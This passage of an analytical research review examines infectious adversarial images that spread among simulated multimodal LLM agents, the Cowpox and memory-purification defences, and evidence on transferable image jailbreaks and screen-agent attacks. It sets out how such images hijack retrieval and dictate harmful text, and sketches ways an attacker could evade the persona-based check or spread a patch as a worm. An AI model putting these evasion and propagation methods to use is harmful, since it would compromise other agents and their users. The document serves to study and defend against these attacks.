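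The cure worked better when agents had longer chat histories. The current infection ratio peaked lower and came closer to zero late in the run. This supports the claim that an agent retrieves the cure mainly while its history contains harmful text. It also means the default history of three entries is a fairly hard test of the cure.

Another simulation started with ten different virus images spread among random agents. Wu and colleagues also changed the retrieval module to pick one of the three highest-scoring pictures at random, with unequal probabilities. They plot the outcome but draw no conclusion from it in the text. The new rule makes defense harder in at least one way. A cure that ranks first normally stops its carrier from sending the virus image at all, but now the carrier still sometimes sends a virus image ranked second or third. The rule also weakens the virus images, so the test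 doesn't isolate the effect of having ten of them.

A more informative test used a mixed population, in which each agent received at random one of two models, LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP, and one of two retrieval encoders, CLIP or DINOv2. The virus image was less effective than in a uniform population, but the cure worked almost as well. Gu and colleagues had mixed the same two models and still infected nearly every agent, but their agents all retrieved pictures in the same way. Wu and colleagues say the cure lost less of its effect because it has to work only on the retrieval encoders, not on the models. They don't explain how an agent uses DINOv2, which was trained only on images, to match a written plan to pictures, so it is hard to tell how ordinary agents would retrieve pictures in such a system.

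### What the agents can do after the cure

An agent that no longer writes the harmful string may still be of little use. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave every agent requests from LLaVA-Bench, a set of test questions about pictures, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score the replies. The scores fell sharply during an attack but eventually recovered with four defended agents.

The researchers also tested whether a cure made from a virus image restores what the original picture showed. They turned 200 ordinary pictures into virus images, turned those into cures, and compared the agents' answers about each version with their answers about the original. The overlap in wording (BLEU) was at most 0.01 for the virus images and between 0.82 and 0.87 for the cures. A measure of similarity in meaning rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. In one example from the paper, agents shown the cure described people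 walking down a dirt road, as they had with the original.

A cure made from a different, harmless picture replaces the virus image in the album, so anything useful the image still contained is lost. Wu and colleagues list this loss as a limitation of their method. Their only remedy so far is for defended agents to back up the pictures they see in normal chats.

They also name repetitive conversation as a limit. The defended agents tend to choose only one or two cures, and as these spread, the whole population ends up discussing the same few pictures. The researchers suggest temporarily switching off retrieval and having the defended agents send cures based on different pictures, but they did not test this.

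Ma and colleagues measured the repetition when they reran Cowpox. They used the entropy of retrieval, which is zero when all the agents fetch the same picture and grows as their choices spread over more pictures. They added it up over the rounds and compared the total with that of an unattacked population. In the run with pixel changes of up to 16 steps, the total with Cowpox was 53% of normal by round 32 and 42% by round 64. If the variety in the normal population stays roughly constant, entropy in the second half of the run was about 32% of normal with Cowpox and about 18% without any defence. Only 7% of the agents were misbehaving at round 24 with Cowpox, so the repetition in the second half of that run came mainly from the cure itself rather than the virus image.

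Agents can get high scores from GPT-4o despite this loss of variety, because an agent can answer a test question well and still send the same fishbowl image to every agent it meets.

### When the attacker answers the cure

Wu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who turns the cure into a new virus image. They released the new image at round 65 of a 128-round run with four defended agents. A second outbreak followed, with a much lower peak than the first. They conclude that some agents were also immune to the new image, because the cure's retrieval score was so high that the attacker could hardly exceed it without giving up control over what the models wrote.

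This explanation is plausible, but other causes could have produced the same curve. The new image may have been a poor one, and Wu and colleagues don't report how much computation they used to make it. It may also have spread poorly in its first few rounds by chance. Releasing the same image into a population that had never received a cure would have distinguished between these explanations. If it had caused a large outbreak there, the earlier cure would explain the lower peak.

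A single exchange also cannot show how a longer contest would go, since the attacker can take the next cure and try again. Each outbreak might be smaller than the last, as retrieval scores approach their maximum and leave less room for harmful control. Or the outbreaks might stay about the same size, and the population would never be safe for long. The attacker could also switch to a harmful string that the inspector tends to miss. Ma and colleagues argue, but did not test, that an attacker can get past any such cure by training a more easily retrieved virus image, because attack and defence pursue the same objective.

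### The rerun by Ma and colleagues

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the attack and the cure in only one simulated environment. They expect the cure to work wherever the attack does, because both spread by nearly the same mechanism. Ma and colleagues reran Cowpox as a comparison for their own defence, using the same environment, number of agents and rounds, and memory lengths. Their rerun provides a second set of measurements, but it can't test whether the cure works in other environments. Their attacks began with four seed agents, and they don't state how many agents they defended.

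In most of their tests, every agent misbehaved at least once. The results for two of the virus images show that the papers differ less than this suggests:

| | 6-pixel border, original | 6-pixel border, rerun | Pixel change up to 16 steps, original | Pixel change up to 16 steps, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative ratio at round 24 | 80% | 100% | 77% | 87% |
| Final cumulative ratio | 91–95% | 100% | 90–95% | 95% |
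| Highest current ratio | 74% | 50% | 69% | 41% |

(The original figures are for cures made from the virus image. Their final ratios are ranges because only the value at round 32 and the failure to reach 95% are known.)

For the pixel change, the final cumulative ratios agree, and the population recovers in both papers. Ma and colleagues write that the current ratio rose in the early rounds and later dropped to zero. The results differ for the border image, for which the rerun had a lower peak but still infected every agent at some point.

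A long outbreak of moderate size can lead nearly every agent to misbehave at least once. In the rerun, the current ratio for the border image was 48% at both round 16 and round 24. Half of the agents that misbehave in a round are answerers, so at that ratio each agent has about a 24% chance per round of giving a harmful answer. Only about one agent in nine would avoid this for eight rounds, and most of the agents had already misbehaved before those rounds.

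The outbreak may have lasted so long because the cure barely outranked the virus image, which the published stopping rule allows. But in the run with the pixel change, the current ratio had fallen to 20% by round 16. The two cures evidently differed greatly in strength, even though the same team made them with the same method.

Starting with four seed agents instead of one puts the attack three or four rounds ahead, which helps to explain the high ratios at round 8. But extra seeds hardly changed the peak in tests by Wu and colleagues, so they probably don't explain the difference between 91–95% and 100%.

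The strength of the virus images is a more likely reason. If four of 128 agents start with a perfect virus image, the round-by-round rule predicts that 51% will carry it at round 8. Ma and colleagues found 53% of undefended agents misbehaving at that round in the run with the 16-step pixel change. If only one agent starts with the image, the rule predicts 94% at round 16, but the undefended populations of Wu and colleagues had reached only 34% to 62%. Bad luck in the first rounds typically delays an attack by one or two rounds, but these attacks were three to six rounds late. Wu and colleagues' virus images probably failed on some of the agents, perhaps because the talkative prompts make the attack harder. Ma and colleagues don't say which prompts they used.

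A weaker virus image would also explain why some agents escaped in the original runs. With the 6-pixel border, 25 agents had not yet misbehaved by round 24. If about half of the population misbehaved in each of the next eight rounds and every agent was equally vulnerable, only two or three of those 25 should have escaped by luck, but twelve escaped. Part of the protection that Wu and colleagues attribute to the cure may come from agents that their virus image could not easily control. An undisclosed difference in the number of defended agents could also contribute, and so could chance, since both sides appear to have used single runs.

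Ma and colleagues also tested Cowpox on populations running three other openly available models, using the 16-step pixel change. The cumulative ratio reached 100% with all three. The current ratio at round 24 was 53% with InternVL2 and 67% with Qwen2-VL, compared with 7% with LLaVA-1.5. All the infection figures for InstructBLIP are identical to those for InternVL2, so at least one of the two sets is probably a copying error. If the other figures are right, the cure's effectiveness depends on which model the agents run, even though the cure has to work only on retrieval. One possible reason is that different models write different plans, and a cure fitted to one plan may match another model's plans less well. Another possible reason is that the inspector ran on the same model as the agents and was worse at recognising harmful answers.

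## Removing the image from each agent's memory instead

Ma and colleagues object that a circulating cure, even when it works, brings suppression rather than recovery. The harmful output stops, but most agents then keep retrieving the same cure image, and copies of the virus image may remain unused in their albums. Ma and colleagues instead propose Foresight-Guided Local Purification, which searches each agent's album for the virus image and deletes it, so no new image has to circulate.

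### What a successful cure does to variety

Their objection rests on retrieval entropy, the measure of variety from their rerun of Cowpox. If picture i accounts for a share p_i of all retrievals, the entropy is

−Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

If clean agents retrieve ten pictures equally often, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. When half of the agents retrieve only the cure and the rest still choose evenly among the ten pictures, it is 2.66 bits, a fifth below normal. It falls to 0.80 bits when 90% retrieve only the cure, 0.11 at 99%, and zero at 100%, so most of the variety disappears late in the cure's spread.

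The proof by Ma and colleagues follows the same reasoning. As the share of agents carrying the cure approaches 100%, the entropy of the whole population approaches that of the carriers, which Ma and colleagues assume is about zero. They conclude that a successful cure causes an irreversible loss of diversity.

The algebra is correct, but their measurements don't support the assumption that cure carriers retrieve almost nothing else. In their rerun of Cowpox, entropy in the second half was about 30% to 63% of normal, depending on the virus image, again assuming that normal variety stays roughly constant. In two settings, a 10-pixel border and pixel changes of up to 8 steps, the cumulative score was higher at round 64 than at round 32, so variety was recovering. One likely reason is that ordinary pictures can outrank the cure again once the harmful text has left an agent's history.

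The text of the chats also narrowed less than the choice of pictures. Ma and colleagues measured how widely the chats were spread around their average meaning. At round 64, this spread was 0.38 in a population that had never been attacked and averaged 0.38 over the Cowpox runs. The average meaning had moved further from normal with Cowpox than with Ma and colleagues' own defence. The agents were apparently talking about different subjects than usual, but about a similar range of them.

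Wu and colleagues found that answer quality recovered, but their tests supplied the pictures. Whether the lost variety matters depends on what the agents are used for. It would matter little for an assistant that answers questions about its user's photographs, but a great deal for robots that share what their cameras see, if they kept sending each other the same picture.

### How an agent checks itself

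The defence relies on the fact that a virus image makes different agents behave alike. Before an agent chats with anyone, its program runs a rehearsal:

1. It draws four personas at random from a pool, each with a name, a gender and a personality, and forms two pairs.
2. In each pair, one persona questions the other about a picture retrieved from the agent's real album, following the steps of an ordinary chat. Nothing leaves the agent.
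3. The program calculates the entropy of the retrieved pictures. It also calculates the variety of the text, defined as one minus the average similarity between the embeddings of the simulated chats.
4. It flags the agent as infected if both values are at or below their thresholds.

Ma and colleagues choose a percentage and set each threshold so that this percentage of measurements from clean populations falls below it. Some false alarms are therefore expected. A lower threshold would reduce them but miss more carriers.

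With two simulated chats, the entropy is zero if both use the same picture and one bit if they don't. A clean agent with ten pictures equally likely to be retrieved would use the same one twice in 10% of checks, so entropy alone would often raise a false alarm. In a test of the measures separately and together, entropy alone flagged 12.3% of clean agents and 96.7% of carriers. The text measure alone flagged 7.5% and 91.3%, and both together flagged 6.8% and 95.4%. With the same threshold and chats, the combined rule can't catch more carriers than the text measure alone, so the thresholds or the simulated chats must have differed between these tests.

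The personas are essential, as the results for different numbers of them show:

| Personas | Carriers flagged (recall) | Clean agents flagged | Flagged agents that were carriers (precision) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 30.0% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 84.2% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 5.5% | 88.5% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 5.5% | 88.5% | 4.0 |

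With one or two personas, the check flags clean agents about as often as carriers. Two personas form a single pair, so there is no second chat to compare with the first. Ma and colleagues chose four personas as a compromise between accuracy and time.

### Finding and deleting the image

A flag shows that an album probably contains a virus image, but not which picture it is. The program first compares the average meaning of this round's simulated chats with the previous round's. A large change suggests that the image has just arrived, so the program then deletes the newest picture in the album and the newest entry in the chat history.

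If the change is small, the image has probably been there for some time, and the program searches the album by repeated halving. Suppose the virus image is the fourth of ten pictures. The program checks each half of the album, and only the first five pictures raise an alarm. It splits these into groups of two and three and checks both. It does not split groups of three or fewer, so it deletes every picture in the group that raises the alarm, including one or two harmless ones.

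Ma and colleagues tested the deletion step on 1,000 agents, of which 40% had two virus images, 40% had one and 20% had none. The step removed 97.7% of the virus images and kept 80.6% of the harmless pictures. Deleting the newer half of every flagged album removed only 51.7% of the virus images.

The size of the final groups is enough to explain the lost pictures. If the search always found the right groups in ten-picture albums and made no other errors, it would keep 80.4% of the harmless pictures, almost exactly the observed figure. Searching down to single pictures would save more of them, but the check is less informative on small groups, because two simulated chats that choose evenly between two pictures retrieve the same picture half the time.

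### How often the check is wrong

Across eight kinds of virus image, the check detected 88.4% to 100% of the carriers and wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of the clean agents. Its precision was 84.7% to 88.2%. Ma and colleagues say 70% of the agents in this test carried the virus image, but these rates are consistent only if 30% did. They probably reported the share of clean agents by mistake.

The difference matters because precision depends on how common carriers are. When an attack starts with four carriers among 128 agents, a false alarm rate of 6.5% produces about eight false alarms and at most four correct ones. In a clean population, every alarm is false. At the same rate, over 64 rounds, an average agent would receive about 32 new pictures, be flagged about four times, and lose at least some harmless pictures.

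### Results with 128 agents

Ma and colleagues ran the defence on all 128 agents for 64 rounds, with the default memory lengths and four seed agents. Without a defence, every agent misbehaved at least once. With the defence, no agent misbehaved in five of the eight attack settings, and two, four and seven agents did in the remaining settings. The highest cumulative infection ratio they report is 5.47%, or seven of the 128 agents, all of which had misbehaved by round 8. The current infection ratio never exceeded 3.1%.

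In the runs with no misbehaviour, the defence had deleted every copy of the virus image before the first chat. The attacker never planted another, so nothing could spread. These runs therefore mainly test whether four checks succeed at the start. The detection rates fit this explanation, since the three settings in which some agents misbehaved (borders of 6 and 8 pixels, and pixel changes of up to 8 steps) are among the four in which the check missed the most carriers.

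A harder test began with up to 32 seed agents. The current ratio rose briefly, but the defence brought it back to zero within two or three rounds. With longer albums, of up to 15 pictures, the ratio also rose briefly at the start.

The basic model explains why the outbreaks are so short. Let d be the probability that the check finds and removes the image from a carrier before a round begins. Only a share 1 − d of the carriers can then pass it on. While carriers are rare,

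next c ≈ (1 − d)c + β(1 − d)c/2.

Compared with the original equation, the defence raises γ to d and lowers β to (1 − d)β. The recovery threshold β ≤ 2γ becomes (1 − d)β ≤ 2d, or

d ≥ β/(2 + β).

Even if β = 1, the check has to succeed only one time in three, because it runs before every round and gets many chances to find the same copy. A filter that examines each picture once, on arrival, would have to succeed 90% of the time. Multiplying the detection rates by the 97.7% removal rate gives a d between about 0.86 and 0.98, so a carrier would infect fewer than 0.1 others on average.

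This calculation assumes each check is an independent attempt. The random personas help make the checks independent, but the check may repeatedly miss the image in some albums. Agents with those albums would then spread the image almost as if there were no defence.

Ma and colleagues also present a theorem stating that their defence clears the population and restores its normal retrieval entropy. The proof assumes that new infections stop and that infected agents get cleaned, which is what the defence is supposed to achieve. The proof also doesn't account for harmless pictures deleted by mistake. The evidence that the defence works therefore comes from the detection tests and the simulations, not from the theorem.

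### Other models and the cost to variety

With LLaVA-1.5, retrieval entropy stayed at 100% of normal at every reported round. The score probably has a ceiling, since the defended agents' chats differed from the clean population's on the text measures. Still, the false alarms evidently did little damage with LLaVA-1.5.

Ma and colleagues repeated the test with InternVL2, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL. No agent misbehaved with any of these models, but the variety sometimes fell. With InternVL2, the cumulative entropy score dropped to 73% of normal by round 32 and 54% by round 64. The score for the second half of the run alone was therefore about 36% of normal, no better than in some of the Cowpox runs with LLaVA-1.5. Ma and colleagues leave out the InternVL2 score when they summarise the results for the different models.

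False alarms are the most likely cause, because no agent in that run produced the harmful text. If InternVL2 writes similar chats for different personas, the check will mistake clean agents for carriers more often. No new pictures enter the simulated population, so a picture is gone for good once the defence deletes its last copy. Removal therefore lost some variety, but it still preserved much more than Cowpox, which had a cumulative score of 18% by round 64 on the same model.

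### Every agent or a few

The comparison between the two defences is uneven because the removal method runs on every agent, while Cowpox ran on about 3% of them.

Removal would achieve very little at that coverage. Suppose the check never fails on the agents that run it, β = 1 and albums hold ten pictures. A carrier without the check would infect ten others if no agents were protected. That number falls below one only if at least 90% of the agents run the check. If only half did, nearly all the others would become carriers. The protected half would not pass the image on, but they would still see it whenever a carrier questioned them. Each would answer a carrier in about a quarter of the rounds and could misbehave every time.

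If the defender controls every agent, removal protects them much faster than Cowpox does, and it doesn't require knowing any model's internal parameters. Cowpox needs the retrieval encoder's parameters to calculate the cure. Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that their defender has no access to the models or the retrieval modules at all, but the simulated chats have to use both.

The defence also takes more computation than the running time of 2.0 for four personas suggests, because that figure is relative to the version with one persona, not to a population without a defence. In a real chat, the model writes three texts. With the defence, each of the two agents first simulates two such chats, which adds twelve texts. The model therefore does roughly five times as much writing, and any album search adds further work. Ma and colleagues suggest running the simulations while a device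 is idle, which would work if the agents do not chat too often.

A defender with full control could use a method that needs less computation, which neither group tested. Each agent would check its own questions and answers with an inspector like the one in Cowpox, and delete the picture whenever the inspector flagged the text as harmful. This would take one extra reply per text and would not penalise an agent for having a narrow range of interests. It would miss harmful text that the inspector does not recognise, and the persona check could do better there. Comparing the two methods would show how much the rehearsals add.

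### An attacker who works around the check

In these simulations, the seed agents also run the defence and usually delete the virus image from their own albums. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker has only inserted an image into someone else's agent. But Wu and colleagues also consider an attacker who hosts an agent in the system and could switch off its defence.

An agent controlled by the attacker would keep sending the image even if every other agent deleted it before the next round. With one such agent among 128, about 22% of the others would answer it at least once in 64 rounds, and with four, about 64% would. Each agent that answered could misbehave in that chat. The current ratio would stay at a few percent while the cumulative ratio kept rising. A cure has the same weakness, because it doesn't control which image the attacker's agent sends. The defender would have to identify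 and exclude that agent. For agents that exchange text, *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that treats attacking agents and the agents they have converted as separate threats.

Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to design an image that evades their check. A virus image works by producing the same behaviour everywhere, and the check detects that repetition. They did not test this claim, whereas Wu and colleagues simulated at least one attack designed to get around their own cure.

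The argument holds for an image that wins every retrieval and always produces the same string, but an attacker does not need either property. The attacker could design an image that produces differently worded harmful text for different profiles, which would keep the text measure above its threshold. The attacker could also deliberately weaken the image so that it wins, say, only 30% of retrievals. Both simulated chats would then retrieve it in only 9% of checks, so a copy would usually survive for many rounds. With ten-picture albums, each carrier would infect about 1.3 others before losing the image, and the infection would grow slowly. A stronger image would die out because the check would find it sooner. Using more personas would probably make a weak image easier to detect, at the running times in the table above.

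## Evidence from outside the simulated chats

To spread among real agents, an image has to control the models of many agents, still work after being stored and sent, be selected during retrieval, and reach new agents often enough to multiply. Other researchers have tested these requirements separately, and have worked most on the first. For that requirement, Gu and colleagues gave the attacker the easiest case by fitting the virus image to every model in the population.

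### Jailbreak images on unfamiliar models

In 2024, evidence suggested that a jailbreak image rarely works on a model other than the one it was made for. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 openly available models that read images and text in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They made jailbreak images for 30 of these models, one model at a time, then showed each image to the other models along with harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the replies were. Every image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on other models, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Images made for eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

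The exceptions were three close relatives of the attacked model, which started from the same parameters but received extra training data. The attack raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training also weakened the attack. An image fitted to a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% when tested after three passes, compared with about 30% without any attack. The attack became strong again only when Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the image to eight close relatives of the target, and it still failed on a relative whose training had an additional stage.

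A population that runs one version of one open model is therefore the best case for an attacker, and the main simulations used such a population. If some agents moved to a later version, the image might stop working on them, even if nobody had intended the change as a defence. But an attacker who could download both versions could fit the image to both, as Gu and colleagues did with two unrelated models.

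*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes a reason for these failures. Models that read images usually start as text models, and an added component converts each picture into internal signals. On this account, an altered picture acts like direct interference with one model's internal activity, which differs between models, whereas all the models learned to read text. To test this, the researchers attacked the same family of models with text and found jailbreaks that did carry over, especially between models built on related language models. If this explanation is right, a mixed population might resist infectious images better than infectious text.

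Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they were not ruling out such attacks, and later work reports more success. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) claim strong transfer from an image fitted to a single model. Their test set includes six open models and three commercial ones, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku. The commercial models are all small versions, so success on them would be weak evidence about the strongest models.

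*Seeing No Evil* (2026) gives rates for larger commercial models from 2024. The researchers fitted images to Qwen-VL, an open model, then tested them on the commercial models with four sets of harmful requests. On average, the attack produced harmful replies to 17.0% of requests with GPT-4o, 29.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with between 6% and 12% for an earlier type of attack. Rates varied widely between sets of requests, with Gemini at 11.4% on one and 58.7% on another. The attack could change every pixel by up to 32 steps, twice the larger limit in the main infection tests.

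In all these tests, somebody types a harmful request and the image only has to stop the model from refusing. A virus image has to make the asker's model write a harmful string in the middle of an ordinary chat, with no harmful request to start from. But it needs only one fixed string, while a jailbreak image should work with many different requests. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate α on a model the attacker has not seen.

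### Misread pictures on current models

Results are very different when the attacker only wants a model to mistake one picture for another. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 pictures so that models would describe each as a different scene of the attacker's choosing. They fitted the changes to three versions of CLIP, without using the models they were attacking. They counted an attack as successful when another model rated the attacked model's description as close enough to a description of the chosen scene.

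On ten leading commercial models, the attack succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. The attack changed each pixel by at most 16 steps, the same limit that Gu and colleagues used for their stronger pixel attack. With a limit of 8 steps, the average over six of the models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%.

Two other papers support this. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no safer against this attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that consistently outperformed earlier ones on both open and closed models.

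More reasoning didn't reliably help either. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, the attack success rate rose from 64% to 70%.

The methods have improved quickly. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, two attacks published in 2025 succeeded in 2.1% and 0.6% of cases on the ten commercial models, while two from later that year reached 36.2% and 44.0%. Someone who tested only the first two would have concluded that these images do not carry over between models. The failures from 2024 also warrant some caution, although nobody has shown a comparable improvement for images that dictate a model's exact words.

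A misread picture can do harm without a jailbreak. In another test, Nie and colleagues asked models to check pictures for illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content. Their changes to the pictures cut the average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% with GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% with Claude Opus 4.8. Robots that share camera images could likewise pass around a picture of a blocked road that each robot reads as clear. The robots would still be following their instructions, and an inspector looking for harmful text would find none.

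*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single pattern of changes that can be added to many pictures. The pattern misled GPT-4o in 61.7% of cases and Gemini 2.0 in 56.7% when it was added to pictures that had not been used to make it. If a virus image could work in the same way, blocking known copies would not be enough, because the attacker could put the same pattern on a new picture each time.

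### Agents that read screens

Gu and colleagues named screenshots as a more realistic route for their attack. They were thinking of agents that operate a computer or phone by looking at its screen, and suggested that even an app icon could carry the image. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea on agents running on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model, in a simulated Windows environment. A separate program, the screen parser, labelled the buttons and text on each screenshot before it went to the model.

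The attacker controlled a patch covering about one seventh of the screen, much more than an app icon. The patch was either part of the desktop background or a picture in a post on Bluesky, a social network. It had to make the model write a short program that would either exhaust the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. The user had asked for something harmless, and only an exact copy of the program counted as a success. This task is much closer to what a virus image has to do than the jailbreak tests are.

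A patch fitted to one task and one screenshot always worked on that pair, but never on a different screenshot. The researchers then fitted patches to 12 tasks and 12 screenshots together and tested them on 12 new tasks and 12 new screenshots. The table gives the results for the Bluesky post. The first figure in each cell is for a model that always picks the most probable next word, and the second for one that picks words with ordinary randomness.

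| Conditions | Memory program | Website program |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and screenshots used in fitting | 100%, 90% | 100%, 92% |
| New tasks and screenshots | 100%, 75% | 100%, 84% |
| New tasks and screenshots, different screen parser | 62%, 29% | 98%, 71% |
| New screenshots, after the agent has found its own way to the site | 67%, 45% | 42%, 38% |

The first two rows support the claim that one image can control a model across texts the attacker has never seen. They also give a rough idea of how much a simplification in the infection simulations matters, where the agents always picked the most probable word. With ordinary randomness, between 75% and 84% of the attempts still succeeded on new tasks and screenshots. The rates were clearly lower in the last row, which is the most realistic test because the agent arrives with a record of its earlier steps.

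Aichberger and colleagues fitted one patch to three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it succeeded at least 90% of the time on each. It failed on a fourth version not used in the fitting, even though one of the three was the same model with additional training to follow instructions. The patch made the desired program slightly more probable, but the agent did not reliably write it. This matches what Schaeffer and colleagues had found a year earlier on a task closer to infection.

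### Whether agents pass the picture on

No patch spread from one agent to another in these tests. Aichberger and colleagues point out that a malicious program could like, comment on or share the post that contains the patch, which would make the program a computer worm (a program that spreads without human help). They did not measure this, and neither of their two programs shares anything.

The proposal replaces several parts of the simulated chats. A screen-reading agent doesn't need an album, because the social network stores the image. It also doesn't need to retrieve the image by matching it to a plan, because the network's ranking of posts and the user's request determine what appears on the screen. Agents stop encountering the image when the post sinks out of view.

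This report's own rough calculation shows what such a worm would need to spread. Suppose 20 other agents look at each shared post, a tenth of them run a model that the patch can control, and the patch succeeds half the time. Each share then leads to 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 further share, which is the threshold for growth. If a fifth of the agents ran that model, each share would lead to two more. Only the success rate has any basis in the tests, which assumed that the post was at the top of the feed.

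The picture would also have to still work after being uploaded. In the multi-step test, the researchers inserted the patch into the screenshots themselves, so they didn't test the effect of any changes a network makes to uploaded pictures. They did account for screenshots being shrunk before the model reads them. In the infection simulations, Gu and colleagues showed that images can survive resizing and compression, but only after optimizing them to withstand this damage and allowing larger changes to the images. A network that cropped pictures or displayed them at varying sizes would be a harder test than either.

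For agents with albums, almost all the evidence on this link comes from the simulations, whose rules guarantee that every answerer stores the picture and that every copy stays intact. A real assistant might keep only a written summary, leaving no picture to send on, or ask its user before forwarding the picture. Either behavior would matter more than small differences in how well the image controls a model.

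### Retrieval by an unfamiliar encoder

Nie and colleagues' success in making models misread pictures makes it more plausible that the retrieval step would transfer to other models. An image is retrieved when its embedding lies close to the embeddings of many plans. Nie and colleagues also rely on embeddings, moving a picture's embedding towards those of a chosen scene and its captions. Their pictures mislead models with different encoders, which suggests that the encoders organise images in similar ways. When they compared some open models directly, they found that the later layers of the CLIP encoders resembled those of the models under attack.

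An image's ability to spread therefore probably carries over between systems better than its ability to dictate an exact string. Nobody has tested this prediction on infectious images, and getting a description to roughly match one chosen scene is easier than getting an image to outrank nine others for nearly every plan. Still, the failed attacks in the original simulations showed the same pattern, since retrieval stayed reliable while control over the wording weakened.

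An attacker would not need this transfer if all the agents shared an encoder with public parameters. Ma and colleagues attribute the spread of virus images to shared visual encoders.

Many systems may work differently. If an agent searches written descriptions of its pictures, the attacker's image must first cause a model to write a description that matches later searches. The misreading attacks could do this for one subject, such as a market scene. But an image that matched only plans about markets would spread slowly among agents that talk about many things. If an agent finds pictures by date or file name, changing the pixels doesn't help the attacker get the image retrieved.

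### Contacts and the size of the population

A large population gives an attacker many targets, but it helps a jailbreak spread between agents only if they pass pictures to one another. Aichberger and colleagues note that chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. If screen-reading agents became as common, they argue, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems. This argument is about scale, and it would hold even if the agents never exchanged pictures, because the attacker could reach them all through advertisements or public posts.

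This also gives attackers less reason to use an infectious image in some settings. Contagion saves effort when an attacker can reach only one member of a closed group, such as a company's robots. Where anyone can publish a picture that many agents will see, the attacker could publish it many times. The damage would be greater if the agents also shared the picture, but the attack wouldn't depend on it.

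Estimating the risk from contagion requires knowing how many pictures an agent receives from other agents, how many of those senders run the same model or encoder, and how often the groups overlap. These can't be estimated from the number of running agents alone. A few hundred agents that share a folder of pictures are much closer to the simulated population than a million assistants that each serve one user and never exchange files, since each of those assistants is a separate target.

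### How much sharing is enough

Exact control transfers poorly to other models, which supports a sceptical reading of the original result. On this reading, Agent Smith describes a laboratory population in which all agents run the same model, the attacker can download that model, the agents treat every picture as worth keeping, and nothing comes in from outside. If the agents ran a different model, the image would probably no longer control what they write. The failures on closely related models in two independent sets of experiments are good evidence for this.

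But the image can spread even if the agents aren't all alike. The following calculation extends the earlier album model. Suppose albums hold ten pictures and some agents have a retrieval encoder that favours the virus image. Only those agents send the image, and they always do so when they carry it. If all the agents mix at random, the effective β is the share of agents with such an encoder, so the image can spread once that share exceeds a tenth.

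If a fifth of the agents favour the image, it ends up in about 84% of all albums. If the same fifth are also the only agents whose model obeys the image, most carriers do nothing with it, and about 10% of the population misbehaves in any one round. Diversity therefore greatly reduces the harm in this example but doesn't stop the spread. It would stop the spread if no more than a tenth of the population shared any one encoder and the image failed completely on the other encoders.

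This somewhat supports the second reading, that the simulations are an early warning for populations that share a few models. Agents built by one company may all run the same version of one model, so an attacker would need to defeat only that version. An attacker without its parameters would need an image that was made using an open model but also works on the company's. Such an image should work on most of the agents, because they are nearly identical.

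Average success rates understate this risk, because an attacker can test images before releasing one. Suppose only 5% of images carry over to a particular commercial model. An attacker who tries 50 independent images on an ordinary account has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. This reasoning fails if the true rate for exact control is close to zero, which is compatible with the experiments with Llama. It also assumes the company does not notice the tests.

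News reports would be a poor way to decide between the readings. An image that spread without producing harmful text might go unnoticed because the agents would appear to chat normally. Someone investigating a burst of strange replies might also check only the text logs and not the albums. A lack of recorded outbreaks would also be expected if few deployed agents store and forward pictures. It would then reflect how rare those conditions are, and would be almost no evidence of how agents would fare if the conditions became common.

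A more useful test would be to fit an image to open models, then release it among agents that run a closed model and use a retrieval encoder the attacker has not seen. The researchers would have to count the agents that carry the image as well as those that misbehave. If the image disappeared from the albums, that would strongly support the sceptical reading. If it filled them while the agents kept chatting normally, a later image that also controlled their replies could spread the same way.
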